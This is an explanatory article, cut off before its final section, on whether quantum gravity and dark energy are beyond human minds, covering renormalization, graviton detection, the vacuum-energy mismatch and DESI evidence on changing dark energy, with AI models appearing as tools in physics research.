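# Will quantum gravity and dark energy need a non-human intelligence to solve them?

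## What is being claimed, and about which problems?

Quantum gravity and dark energy are two of the largest unsolved problems in physics. A theory of quantum gravity would describe gravity and quantum phenomena together, but none has yet been established. Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Physicists have worked on quantum gravity for most of a century and on dark energy since 1998. A few have suggested that human minds may never solve these problems, or that machines will solve them first.

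Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist, has made the gloomier suggestion since at least 2005, when he said in Astrobiology Magazine's interview *Expectations For A Final Theory?* (2005) that some levels of reality may have to "await some post-human emergence". In June 2010, as Britain's Astronomer Royal and president of the Royal Society, he told The Sunday Times that even if nature does have a final theory, it might be "just too hard for human brains to grasp". The Daily Mail's *Limitations of human brain mean we may never understand the secrets* (2010) reported his remarks with a reply from the physicist and broadcaster Brian Cox, who found the idea "quite a bleak one" and thought history showed that people do eventually overcome very hard problems.

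Four years later the website Edge asked scientists which idea deserved retirement. Rees (2014), in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, nominated the belief that every scientific problem will eventually be solved. He admitted he was sticking his neck out when he suggested that comprehending some aspects of reality "would require some post-human intellect". In an essay for Prospect he described this more cautiously as a possibility to be open-minded about. Rees (2010), in *In the beginning*, said that physicists may never understand the bedrock of space and time because the mathematics is too hard. But even he, the claim's main advocate, expected people to reach the limits of their understanding first with very complex systems, above all the brain.

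Stephen Hawking's version is older and rather different. It comes from his April 1980 inaugural lecture as Lucasian Professor at Cambridge, "Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?", reprinted in Hawking (1994), *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays*. Hawking considered whether physicists might have a complete theory of all physical interactions by the end of the century, and Johnston (2018), in *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics*, sums up his answer as "maybe". His candidate was N = 8 supergravity. He mentioned computers only in the last few lines, saying that they still needed human direction but, at their current rate of improvement, might well "take over altogether in theoretical physics", so the physicists' role might be ending even if physics was not.

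In that lecture, Hawking thought people had a fair chance of finding the final theory within twenty years, and that computers might put them out of work at about the same time. Nothing he said there implies that the theory is too hard for people. Near the end of the century, he conceded in *The Theory of Everything* that they were not going to "quite make it". Rees's claim is about what human minds can do at all, while Hawking's is about who will do the work, so the two need separate evidence.

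### Why gravity and quantum mechanics do not fit together

General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, is the current theory of gravity. In it, gravity is not a pull across empty space. Matter and energy curve spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time, and planets and light follow the straightest paths available in the curved geometry. Einstein's equation relates the two:

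G_μν + Λg_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

The G_μν term measures curvature, T_μν on the right measures matter and energy, and Λ is the cosmological constant, a number that matters for dark energy. The theory has an excellent record, and Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts two of its successes. Einstein used the theory to derive a previously unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century, without adjusting anything to make the number fit. He also derived a bending of starlight near the Sun twice as large as the Newtonian estimate, which astronomers confirmed at an eclipse in 1919. General relativity is a classical theory, meaning that its quantities vary smoothly and that one could in principle measure all of them as exactly as one liked.

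Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles, drops that last assumption. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the uncertainty in a particle's position times the uncertainty in its momentum is never less than a fixed minimum (Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2, where ħ is a very small constant of nature). Hawking illustrates this with the atom. In classical physics, an electron circling a nucleus would radiate away its energy and spiral inwards, so every atom would collapse. Under the uncertainty principle, the electron cannot come to rest on the nucleus, because it would then have an exact position and an exact velocity at once. Its lowest-energy state is a spread of probability around the nucleus, and from there it cannot fall any further. In general, the theory predicts probabilities of outcomes.

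Physicists get infinite answers when they apply the same principle to fields, such as the electromagnetic field, which have values at every point in space. They can treat a field as an infinite collection of oscillators. None of these can be perfectly still, so each has a minimum "zero-point" energy, and when physicists add up the effects on an electron, its mass and charge come out infinite. In the late 1940s they found a way around this called renormalization, which absorbs the infinities into a few quantities whose values come from experiment. Electrodynamics needs only two, the electron's mass and charge. Once physicists put in the measured values, the other predictions are finite and agree very well with measurement.

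The trick fails for gravity. Physicists calculate in successive approximations, and for gravity the higher approximations keep producing new kinds of infinity, each of which needs its own measured number to absorb it. Hawking says that theories that need infinitely many measurements have no predictive power. The problem arises because the strength of gravity between particles grows with their energy E, roughly as (E/E_P)², where E_P is about 10¹⁹ GeV. (One GeV is about the energy in the mass of a hydrogen atom.) Far below E_P, the extra terms from the higher approximations are too small to matter, so physicists can calculate small quantum corrections to gravity without difficulty. Near E_P, all the terms matter and the method is useless.

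A rough argument shows why something new should happen there. A particle confined to a region of width L has a momentum of about ħ/L and therefore an energy of about ħc/L. But in general relativity, an energy E inside a region smaller than about GE/c⁴ forms a black hole. The two lengths are equal when L ≈ √(ħG/c³), which is about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Probing anything smaller would take more energy, which would only make a larger black hole. This length and the energy E_P define the Planck scale, where quantum effects of gravity should become strong. No accelerator comes within a factor of a hundred trillion of that energy.

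General relativity also breaks down on its own, because its equations lead to singularities at the big bang and inside black holes, where the gravitational field becomes infinitely strong. A theory of quantum gravity would therefore have to give finite answers at the Planck scale from a limited number of measured inputs, and replace the singularities with a description of what happens there. It would also have to agree with general relativity wherever astronomers have tested it, which rules out many otherwise attractive proposals. The two most developed attempts are string theory, in which particles are vibrations of tiny strings, and loop quantum gravity, in which space itself comes in discrete units.

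### How dark energy was found

The dark energy problem began with an observation that few people expected. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the cosmologist Joshua Frieman began planning a workshop in 1997 on a possible "missing energy" in the universe, and it at first drew a few dozen people. After two rival teams announced results in early 1998 that implied such an energy, many more wanted to come.

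The teams were the Supernova Cosmology Project, led by Saul Perlmutter, and the High-z Supernova Search Team, whose members included Brian Schmidt and Adam Riess. They studied Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all reach nearly the same true brightness, so the fainter one looks, the farther away it is. The light's redshift, the stretching of its wavelengths, gives the factor by which the universe has expanded since the light set out.

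Astronomers assumed that gravity was slowing the expansion. If so, the universe grew faster in the past, so a given amount of stretching took less time and the light had less distance to cover. Supernovae at a given redshift should then have been fairly near and fairly bright. The teams found them fainter than expected. The stretching had taken longer than predicted, so the expansion must have sped up over time. The evidence came from around 50 supernovae, according to Plus Magazine. The Nobel Foundation's *Written in the stars* (2011), from the year Perlmutter, Schmidt and Riess shared the physics prize, compares the finding to throwing a ball into the air and watching it shoot away faster and faster.

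According to Science News Explores' *Scientists Say*, dark energy, whatever it is, makes up about 70 percent of the contents of the universe. Dark matter, an invisible substance that astronomers detect by its gravity, makes up 25 percent, and everything visible makes up the remaining 5 percent.

The simplest candidate is the Λ in Einstein's equation. Einstein added it to balance gravity because he believed, like his contemporaries, that the universe stayed the same size. With a different value, Λ makes the expansion accelerate. Physically, it amounts to a constant energy density of empty space. When the universe doubles in width, the density of matter falls to an eighth while this energy density stays the same, so it eventually dominates. In relativity, the acceleration of the expansion is proportional to −(ρ + 3p/c²), where ρ is the density and p the pressure of what fills space. For ordinary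 matter the bracket is positive, so the expansion slows. An energy that does not thin out as space grows must have negative pressure, p = −ρc², which makes the bracket −2ρ, so the expansion speeds up. Cosmologists write the ratio of pressure to energy density as w, so a cosmological constant has w equal to exactly −1.

There are two difficulties with stopping there. The first is that quantum fields have zero-point energy even in empty space, so physicists should be able to calculate Λ, but the crudest calculation, which adds up the contributions as far as the Planck scale, gives a value about 120 powers of ten too large. This connects dark energy to quantum gravity, because nobody knows how the energy of empty space gravitates without a theory that covers both quantum fields and gravity. The second is that dark energy may not be constant. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné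 mapě*, the galaxy map from DESI, a survey instrument in Arizona, favours a changing dark energy when combined with other data, at between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma depending on the supernova catalogue. Physicists require five sigma to claim a discovery.

### What "solving" them would mean

Headlines about AI "solving" quantum gravity rarely make clear what "solving" means. It could mean at least three things: that AI has written down a consistent theory, that observations have confirmed the theory, or that people understand it.

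The Science 2.0 contributor, a theoretical physicist who has worked on training AI models, thinks that only observation can settle the matter. A proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like, but a physical theory can be consistent and still fail to describe our universe. On this view, an AI that wrote down a mathematically flawless theory of quantum gravity would have added another candidate to string theory and loop quantum gravity. That seems to match what physicists ordinarily mean by an established theory, but it rather understates the value of such a candidate. Nobody has a theory of quantum gravity that all specialists accept as both complete and consistent, and finding one would be the largest advance in the subject for decades, even if it could not yet be tested.

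Dark energy poses a different difficulty, because it already has a consistent description. General relativity with Λ has fitted the data well for most of the time since 1998. Physicists still need observations to determine whether w is −1, and an explanation for the value of Λ. Whether solving dark energy requires that explanation depends on one's standards. Hawking would not call a theory complete if it contained numbers that could take any value one liked. By that standard, even a perfect measurement showing that Λ is constant would leave dark energy unsolved.

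Physicists could also confirm a theory without understanding it. In *Martin Rees*, an interview by The Naked Scientists, Rees imagined a machine that works through the elaborate geometry of string theory and calculates the correct strength of gravity or mass of the electron. Physicists would then have good grounds to trust the theory and could apply it to the early universe, but he added that "we may not really have an insight". This would count as a solution for someone who wants only a confirmed theory, but not for someone who does physics for the moment when a thing becomes obvious in retrospect.

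### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that these problems need a non-human intelligence can be read in three ways. On the weak reading, AI will solve them sooner than humans would. On the practical reading, humans without AI would not solve them in any realistic time. On the strict reading, human minds cannot find, or cannot grasp, the solution at all. If humans cannot find a solution at all, they will not find one in the next few centuries, so a strict claim about finding implies the practical reading. The practical reading does not imply the strict one, and neither guarantees that a machine will succeed where people fail.

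Rees moves between the practical and strict readings. In Prospect he suggested that the truths may be too complex for "unaided human brains", and he spoke of unaided brains again in the *Martin Rees* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. A physicist with a large computer is not unaided, so these remarks support the practical reading at most. The abstract of his Romanes Lecture, on the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* page, goes further and refers to concepts that human brains "(even computer-aided) can't grasp". This is the strict reading, which needs a much stronger argument.

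Most of the evidence from recent AI systems bears on the weak reading. In early 2026 Andrew Strominger, a Harvard theorist, and his colleagues brought OpenAI a problem they were stuck on. It concerned gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei together, and their scattering amplitude, the quantity from which physicists compute how likely particles are to interact in a given way. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), one model proposed the answer and another proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution and checking the calculations by hand. This supports the weak reading. It gives little support to the practical one, because Strominger said his group might have found a clever trick the next day, or might "have never gotten it". It gives no support to the strict reading, since the people involved evidently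 followed the answer once they had it.

Delay is the obvious evidence for the practical reading, but it is poor evidence that a problem lies beyond human minds. Hawking's deadline of 2000 passed without a theory, and a quarter of a century later there still isn't one. But astronomers also knew for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit disagreed with Newton's theory. Someone in 1910 could have concluded that the problem was beyond human minds, and Einstein solved it in 1915. Delay is not good evidence for the weak reading either, because if physicists are stuck for lack of data, a faster thinker would be stuck too.

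The strict reading rests mostly on an argument from evolution. Human brains evolved on the African savannah and have changed little since, so Rees argues that it would be odd if they could understand every aspect of reality when ape brains plainly cannot. If this argument succeeds, it would show that some truths are beyond human understanding, but not that quantum gravity is one of them. It would also give no reason to expect a machine to solve quantum gravity sooner, or ever, because a machine might have limits of its own. Rees himself thinks even the far-future minds he imagines finding string theory easy would probably be baffled by other mysteries.

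### Which non-human intelligence?

When Rees began writing about this, he had in mind post-human intelligence more broadly, not chatbots. In the Astrobiology Magazine interview, he said these minds could be "organic or silicon-based". The organic ones would be descendants of people who had genetically engineered themselves, perhaps to live on other planets. He has also suggested that aliens' brains might give them a quite different perception of reality. In a newspaper essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Are there phenomena in the universe*, Rees wrote that even if a unified theory eludes human brains, the question might still be answered one day, because evolution need not end with humans.

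The discussion is now almost entirely about AI, the only kind of non-human intelligence that has started doing physics. Overbye (2020) reported in *Can a Computer Devise a Theory of Everything?* that physicists thought a computer might devise such a theory, though not soon. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI with a Stanford affiliation, posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity that he had developed over several months with the company's model GPT-6 Astra. Other physicists quickly objected, and Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* quotes Jonathan Oppenheim as saying that the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity.

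Much of this work uses AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) that uses tools such as code and search to work through a task in many steps. The model uses the result of each step to choose the next, until it reaches an answer or a person stops it. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), Chandrasekaran described a division of labour in which the human chooses the question, fixes the physical assumptions and judges whether the results matter, while the agents calculate, try alternative approaches and repeatedly go over the arguments.

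Such systems may not be the kind of mind Rees had in view, which was "as different from us as we are from an insect". The models of 2026 learned their physics from human papers and textbooks. The Russian report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, but the problems called for known methods. The models did almost as well without internet access, perhaps because they had already absorbed so much of the literature. They are certainly not human, but the strict reading requires a mind that can form ideas humans cannot, and being non-human does not show that they can do this.

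## Are these problems held up by missing ideas or by missing evidence?

How much a non-human intelligence could help with quantum gravity and dark energy depends on what is holding physicists up. A better mind might supply a missing idea, but it would still have to wait for a missing measurement. Both problems involve missing ideas and missing measurements, in rather different proportions.

### Why the infinities never stop

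The trouble with quantizing gravity comes down to the units of one constant. The strength of the electromagnetic force is a pure number, about 1/137. Physicists calculate how particles scatter as a series of ever finer corrections, and each further correction carries roughly one more factor of 1/137, almost regardless of the particles' energy. Newton's constant G, which sets the strength of gravity, is not a pure number. In units where ħ and c equal 1, it is 1/E_P², one over the square of the Planck energy. A probability has no units, so G can enter the calculation only when an energy squared multiplies it, and the series looks like this:

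1 + a(E/E_P)² + b(E/E_P)⁴ + …

The infinities appear in the coefficients a, b and so on. Physicists calculate these by adding up processes in which extra particles briefly appear and vanish, called loops after their shape in diagrams. The particles in a loop can have any energy. Because gravity gets stronger with energy, the highest energies contribute most and the sum is infinite. To renormalize the theory, physicists have to add a term of the same form as each infinity. General relativity's own term is proportional to the curvature of spacetime. One loop requires terms in the square of the curvature, two loops require terms in its cube, and so on without end. Each new term brings a new constant to measure.

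Counting units shows only which infinities can occur, and they might still have cancelled. In 1974 Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman found that they cancel at one loop for gravity alone, but not when matter is present. Some hope of further cancellations remained until 1985, when Marc Goroff and Augusto Sagnotti worked out the two-loop case for pure gravity and found an infinite term in the cube of the curvature that did not cancel.

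The method still works at low energies, where the unknown constants hardly matter. John Donoghue showed in the 1990s how to calculate the first quantum correction to Newton's law, and he and his colleagues later settled its size. The correction changes the gravitational energy of two masses a distance r apart by a fraction (41/10π)·Għ/(c³r²). For two protons 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart, that is about 3 parts in 10⁴⁰ of an energy that is already some 10³⁶ times smaller than their electrical energy. So physicists have a quantum theory of gravity that makes definite predictions at ordinary energies, but they have no hope of measuring this correction.

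### How far away the Planck energy is

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the world's most powerful accelerator, collides protons at about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV. The Planck energy is 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, about 10¹⁵ times higher. The leading quantum-gravity correction scales as the square of the ratio of collision energy to Planck energy, so it is of order 10⁻³⁰ in these collisions. Physicists' most precise comparison of theory with experiment, for the electron's magnetism, shows agreement to about one part in 10¹². The correction is about 10¹⁸ times smaller than that.

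Building a bigger collider would not help, because with magnets of a given strength, the energy a ring can reach grows only in proportion to its size. The Large Hadron Collider is 27 kilometres around, so a Planck-energy version would measure about 2,500 light-years around. Hontas Farmer, the theoretical physicist who wrote the Science 2.0 article, refuses to call a theory testable if its only distinguishing prediction needs an accelerator the size of the Earth's orbit. By the same scaling, that accelerator would still fall short of the Planck energy by a factor of about 25 million.

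This is the main reason we have no data to decide between string theory and loop quantum gravity. In string theory, particles are extended, so they never meet at a single point, which avoids the infinities that point-like meetings produce. At long wavelengths the theory reproduces general relativity. Loop quantum gravity starts from the geometry of a slice of space and quantizes it directly, so areas and volumes come in discrete steps. Most theorists expect both the strings and the steps to be near the Planck length in size, which is too small for anyone to detect.

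String theory and loop quantum gravity are also mathematically incomplete. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, lists the gaps before proposing an alternative developed with AI assistance. The series that string theorists use for calculations does not determine the exact answer, even for particles scattering in flat space. In loop quantum gravity, nobody has yet solved the equation governing change over time in a way that both avoids depending on how one slices spacetime and reproduces Einstein's equations at large scales. A good enough mathematician could in principle close these gaps without new observations.

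Ingenuity can also sometimes make very small effects detectable. In 1998 Giovanni Amelino-Camelia and colleagues considered whether quantum gravity makes higher-energy light travel slightly slower or faster, by a fraction E/E_P. The difference would be far too small to detect in a laboratory, but for a 31 GeV photon that has travelled for seven billion years, the delay comes to more than half a second. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope detected such a photon from a short gamma-ray burst, probably produced by two neutron stars merging. The photon arrived within a second of the start of the burst, which ruled out the simplest version of the effect at the Planck scale. However, the test could only detect an effect proportional to the first power of E/E_P, and most versions of quantum gravity do not predict one.

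### Could anyone detect a graviton?

Physicists also lack more basic evidence, since no experiment has shown that gravity is quantum at all. If it is, gravitational waves should come in units called gravitons, much as light comes in photons. Freeman Dyson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, pointed out that gravity need not be quantum just because matter is. He also suspected that no experiment possible in our universe could detect a single graviton.

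One version of his reasoning, which *Gravitational Absorption Lines* (2019) reviews, starts from a simple condition. To catch a graviton reliably, a detector must be larger than the average distance a graviton travels through it before something absorbs it. Suppose the detector consists of N particles of mass m in a region of width R. Each particle presents the graviton with a target whose area is about the square of the Planck length, Għ/c³, or some 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres. The chance of absorption is then roughly N(Għ/c³)/R². Packing in more particles raises the chance, but once their total mass Nm exceeds about c²R/G, the detector collapses into a black hole. With the largest allowed N, the chance comes to about

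ħ/(mcR)

For hydrogen, ħ/(mc) is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres. A detector one metre wide, as dense as it could be without collapsing, would therefore catch about two gravitons in every 10¹⁶. To catch nearly every graviton, it would have to be smaller than one of its own protons. *Gravitational Absorption Lines* extends this conclusion to every kind of bound state and considers whole galaxies as detectors.

The calculation gives the chance of catching one particular graviton, and a small chance matters less when there are very many gravitons. In *Can Gravitons Be Detected?*, Stephen Boughn and Tony Rothman took up Dyson's question and found no law that forbids detection. They could devise an idealized experiment that would work, but not a realistic one. They estimated that a perfect detector with the mass of Jupiter, in close orbit around a neutron star, would register about one graviton in ten years,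 and that any shield thick enough to block the neutrinos that cause confusing signals would itself collapse into a black hole. In *Nonquantum Gravity* (2008), Boughn later distinguished catching a small fraction of passing gravitons, which is possible in an idealized experiment, from catching a given one with reasonable probability, which is impossible even in principle. In *Spin Gravitational Resonance and Graviton Detection*, Quach (2016) examined a method that relies on particles' spins and found that physical law allows it too, but that it is useless in practice.

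Later work was more optimistic. Carney, Domcke and Rodd (2023), in *Graviton detection and the quantization of gravity*, argued that several existing and near-term gravitational-wave detectors could be sensitive to single gravitons. In 2024 Igor Pikovski's group at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a way to detect one. The gravitational waves that the LIGO observatory first detected in 2015 carried roughly 10²⁷ gravitons through every square metre of the Earth. Pikovski's group would cool a heavy metal bar until it vibrates as little as quantum mechanics allows, then watch for its energy to jump by exactly one step. If the jump comes just as LIGO registers a passing wave, the bar has very probably absorbed one of the wave's gravitons. *'Seeing' the quantum ripples of spacetime* (2026) proposes a detector that absorbs a graviton and emits a photon, and claims that this would get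 around Dyson's argument completely.

Detecting such a jump would be a remarkable achievement and consistent with gravitons, but a classical gravitational wave could also make a quantum bar jump by one step. Similarly, an atom has discrete energy levels, so it absorbs energy from light in whole steps even in a calculation that treats the light as a classical wave. Someone who believes that gravity is classical could therefore accept the result without changing their mind.

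### Entangling two masses

Two groups proposed a more decisive test in 2017, one led by Sougato Bose and the other consisting of Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral. It uses entanglement, a quantum link between two objects in which neither has a definite state of its own, only the pair does. Take two tiny diamonds and put each into a superposition of two places at once. Each combination of places puts a different distance between the diamonds and therefore gives them a different gravitational energy. Over a time t, the quantum state of two masses m at a distance d shifts in phase by about

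Gm²t/(ħd)

With masses of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, a distance of 0.2 millimetres and a time of 2.5 seconds, the shift is large, about 0.8 radians. Because the shift differs between the combinations, the diamonds become entangled. The Planck energy does not appear in the calculation. Bose's group avoided the factor of 10⁻³⁰ by using heavy, slow objects instead of fast particles.

According to quantum information theory, two objects that interact only through a classical go-between cannot become entangled, so if gravity entangles the diamonds, it should follow that gravity is not classical. In October 2025 Joseph Aziz and Richard Howl disputed this in Nature. They described matter with quantum field theory, which the original argument did not use, and found that the diamonds could become slightly entangled even if gravity is classical. Other physicists, including Marletto and Vedral, replied that any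 entanglement in that model comes from the quantum matter and that classical gravity does not transmit it. Even if Aziz and Howl are right, the entanglement they predict depends on the masses and distances differently from entanglement caused by quantum gravity, so experimenters could tell the two apart by varying the set-up. The experiment is probably harder to interpret because of this dispute, but still worth doing.

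The experiment is still a proposal. The heaviest particles that experimenters have shown interfering with themselves weigh a few times 10⁻²² kilograms, tens of millions of times less than the diamonds would. A positive result would count heavily against theories in which gravity stays classical, such as Jonathan Oppenheim's. It would not favour string theory over loop quantum gravity, since entanglement is expected under both.

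### The energy of empty space

The situation is nearly the reverse with dark energy. Physicists have known its energy density, the crucial number, since 1998 but cannot explain why it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per cubic metre. If dark energy is the cosmological constant, this density should be related to the zero-point energy of quantum fields.

The crude estimate is easy to reproduce. A wave of frequency ω in a field has a zero-point energy of ½ħω. Short waves fit into a box in greater numbers than long ones, and each has more energy, so the total grows as the fourth power of the highest energy that one includes. If one stops at the Planck length ℓ_P, a single field contributes

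ħc/(16π²ℓ_P⁴) ≈ 3 × 10¹¹¹ joules per cubic metre

which is about 6 × 10¹²⁰ times the measured value. To get the right answer this way, one would have to ignore every wave with an energy above about a hundredth of an electronvolt. Visible light is a couple of hundred times more energetic than that, and nobody doubts that it exists.

Physicists do not take the figure of 10¹²⁰ very seriously as a prediction, because cutting off the sum at a fixed length violates relativity and gives the vacuum the wrong kind of pressure. But more careful calculations, which set the scale using the masses of known particles that physicists make in accelerators, still give a value about 55 powers of ten too high. So the mismatch does not depend on guesses about the Planck scale.

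The mismatch does not strictly contradict any observation either. The Λ in Einstein's equation is a free constant, so physicists can always choose a value that cancels the calculated energy and leaves the small remainder astronomers see. The two numbers would then have to agree to at least 55 digits and differ after that, for no known reason. String theory may offer a way out, since it seems to allow an enormous number of universes with different values of Λ, but few physicists regard that as a derivation. The mismatch is the part of the two problems that most clearly lacks an idea. Telescopes won't find the missing reason, although they might show that dark energy is not constant, which would mean that physicists have been asking about the wrong thing.

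### Is dark energy changing?

DESI, the survey instrument in Arizona, measures the history of the universe's expansion against a natural ruler. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) explains where the ruler comes from. In the hot plasma of the young universe, gravity pulled matter together while the pressure of light pushed it apart, which set off sound waves. When the plasma cooled into atoms, the waves stopped and left a slight excess of matter at the distance they had travelled. As a result, pairs of galaxies today are slightly more likely to be about 490 million light-years apart than they would otherwise be, a pattern visible only across millions of pairs. DESI's astronomers compare the ruler's apparent size at different redshifts to work out how fast the universe was expanding at various times over the last 11 billion years.

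To see whether dark energy has changed, cosmologists fit two numbers to the data:

w(a) = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

Here w is again the ratio of pressure to energy density, and a is the size of the universe relative to today, so a = 1 now and a = ½ when everything was half as far apart. The present value of w is w₀, and w_a describes how w differed in the past. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0. In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) combined three years of DESI data with the cosmic microwave background (light left over from the early universe) and supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey. They found w₀ = −0.75 ± 0.06 and w_a of about −0.86 ± 0.2.

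When the universe was half its present width (a = ½), the formula gives w = −1.18. Below −1, dark energy grows denser as space expands. On this fit it did so until the universe was about 70 percent of its present width, and it has been thinning out since then. Abdul Karim and colleagues note that the simplest models of changing dark energy, which have a single new field, face severe theoretical difficulties in crossing −1. They also point out that the formula is a flexible shape that does not come from any physical theory. When they fitted the same data with a w that never changes, they got −0.971 ± 0.021, which is close to the −1 of a cosmological constant.

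The case that dark energy changes over time comes from a disagreement between data sets. DESI's measurements alone fit a constant Λ well if matter makes up 29.8 percent of the universe. The microwave background also fits a constant Λ, but with 31.7 percent matter, and the supernova data favor even more. The three can agree if dark energy changes. A calibration error could also explain the disagreement, so the strength of the evidence depends a lot on which data one includes.

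| Data | Preference for changing dark energy | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | 1.7 sigma | Abdul Karim and colleagues |
| DESI and microwave background | 3.1 sigma | Abdul Karim and colleagues |
| The same with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8 sigma | Abdul Karim and colleagues |
| The same with Union3 supernovae | 3.8 sigma | Abdul Karim and colleagues |
| The same with Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 4.2 sigma | Abdul Karim and colleagues |

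If dark energy were constant and the error estimates were right, a 4.2-sigma result would occur by chance about once in 37,000 tries, and a 2.8-sigma result about once in 200.

The evidence for changing dark energy got somewhat weaker in 2026, when *DESI DR2 Results IV* added a measurement from more than 820,000 quasars. Quasars are very bright, distant galactic centres, and clouds of hydrogen absorb some of their light on its way to us. The pattern of absorption should on average look the same along the line of sight as across it, but it looks stretched or squashed if astronomers assume the wrong expansion history when they convert redshifts into distances. The measurement tested the expansion to one percent at a time when the universe was 30 percent of its present width. The result agreed very well with a cosmological constant and was about two sigma away from what models of changing dark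 energy predict. The overall preference for changing dark energy was now 2.7 sigma when the data were combined with the microwave background, and 3.2 sigma when supernovae were added as well.

Astronomers had also recalibrated the Dark Energy Survey supernova sample, which was used to get the 4.2 sigma figure, and its disagreement with DESI over the amount of matter fell from 2.9 to 1.9 sigma. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of microwave data from the South Pole Telescope, reports that two of the three supernova samples now give less than three sigma evidence that dark energy changes. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) merges two of the main catalogues into a set of 2,884 supernovae and finds 3.3 sigma evidence for change, but only a weak preference by a Bayesian test, which penalizes a model for having extra numbers to adjust. Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper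 Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, studied how gravity distorts the images of distant galaxies and concluded that the evidence for change comes mainly from distance measurements.

Other surveys have not settled the matter. The Dark Energy Survey combined six years of data on 669 million galaxies with other observations and found w = −0.981, with an error of about 0.02, according to AstroArts' *ダークエネルギーサーベイで6年分のデータ解析完了* (2026). This gave no significant reason to prefer another constant value of w to −1. According to Live Science's *'The dream has come true'*, two leading models fit the survey equally well, but neither explains why matter clumps as it does. Yet Quanta Magazine reported in November that the survey's final results do not quite fit the leading theory. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very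 convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. A figure of around three sigma would not usually justify that much confidence, particularly when it has been falling.

Better data are on the way. DESI finished its five-year map in April 2026, with 47 million galaxies and quasars instead of the planned 34 million or so. The first papers from the full set should appear by 2027, according to Τα Νέα's *Κοσμική ανατροπή* (2026). DESI will go on observing until about 2028, according to tportal's *Najveća 3D mapa svemira bi mogla slomiti modernu kozmologiju*. In the same article, the astrophysicist Kev Abazajian says he thinks a major discovery may be close if DESI and Euclid, a European space telescope with data due later in 2026, find the same kind of change. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is beginning a ten-year survey of about 20 billion galaxies. The 2025 and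 2026 estimates of w₀ and w_a above use no data from Euclid or Rubin, so there is still no independent check from either.

### The argument from missing evidence

All this seems to favour Farmer's view in the Science 2.0 article that only measurement can settle a question about nature, whether the theorist is a human or a machine. Many theories might be consistent and agree with everything physicists have measured so far. To choose between them, someone has to measure something they predict differently, and an AI can't get that new evidence by thinking unless somebody builds instruments for it. Farmer allows that an AI might one day run the experiment, but it would still need the experiment to settle the question.

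General relativity looks like a case where progress needed new ideas rather than new evidence. In 1907 Einstein started from the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, which people had known for centuries and Loránd Eötvös had already tested to better than one part in ten million. Without any new experiment to prompt him, Einstein spent eight years working through difficult geometry to reach a theory that has passed every test since. If one person could do that, a stronger mind might be able to do the same for quantum gravity.

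But Einstein needed measurement more than that story suggests. In 1913 he published an earlier theory with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. When he and his friend Michele Besso used it to calculate the drift of Mercury's orbit, they got 18 arcseconds a century, where astronomers had found 43. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had an internally consistent rival theory in which Mercury's orbit drifts slightly the wrong way and the Sun does not bend light. In 1914, when a German expedition went to the Crimea to measure the bending of starlight during an eclipse, Einstein still expected half the correct amount. The First World War broke out, and the Russians interned the astronomers before they could make the measurement, which would have shown that he was wrong.

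Physicists produced at least three theories of gravity by pure thought in those years, and two were false. The final one gave the right figure for Mercury in November 1915, and observers confirmed its prediction about the bending of starlight in 1919. Farmer is right that measurement decided between them. But the measurement that helped Einstein most was over fifty years old when he used it. Finding the theory required no new evidence, and even choosing between the candidates required only one old number that the right theory would match without adjustment.

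Quantum gravity may have such a number already. A theory that gave 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per cubic metre for the energy of empty space, with nothing adjusted to fit, would impress nearly everyone. So would one that gave the mass of the electron, as the machine Rees imagined might do. Farmer's argument therefore does not show that physicists must wait for new data. It also depends on many consistent theories fitting the existing data, and nobody knows whether they do. General relativity, quantum mechanics and the known particles together constrain a theory so tightly that physicists have yet to complete even one that satisfies them all. There may be thousands of such theories, but if there is only one, a mind that proved this would have solved most of the problem without new data.

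But a machine would face a problem that Einstein did not, because a language model that has read most of the scientific literature has seen every famous measurement, including the value of Λ. Farmer would want to know whether the developers used the result to tune the model, and how many theories they tried before publishing the one that matched. This worry is serious because a machine that can produce thousands of theories could fairly easily match, by accident, a number that astronomers know to a percent or so. As a safeguard, Farmer suggests publishing exact predictions, with their uncertainties, before anyone has the data.

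### Where more intelligence would help

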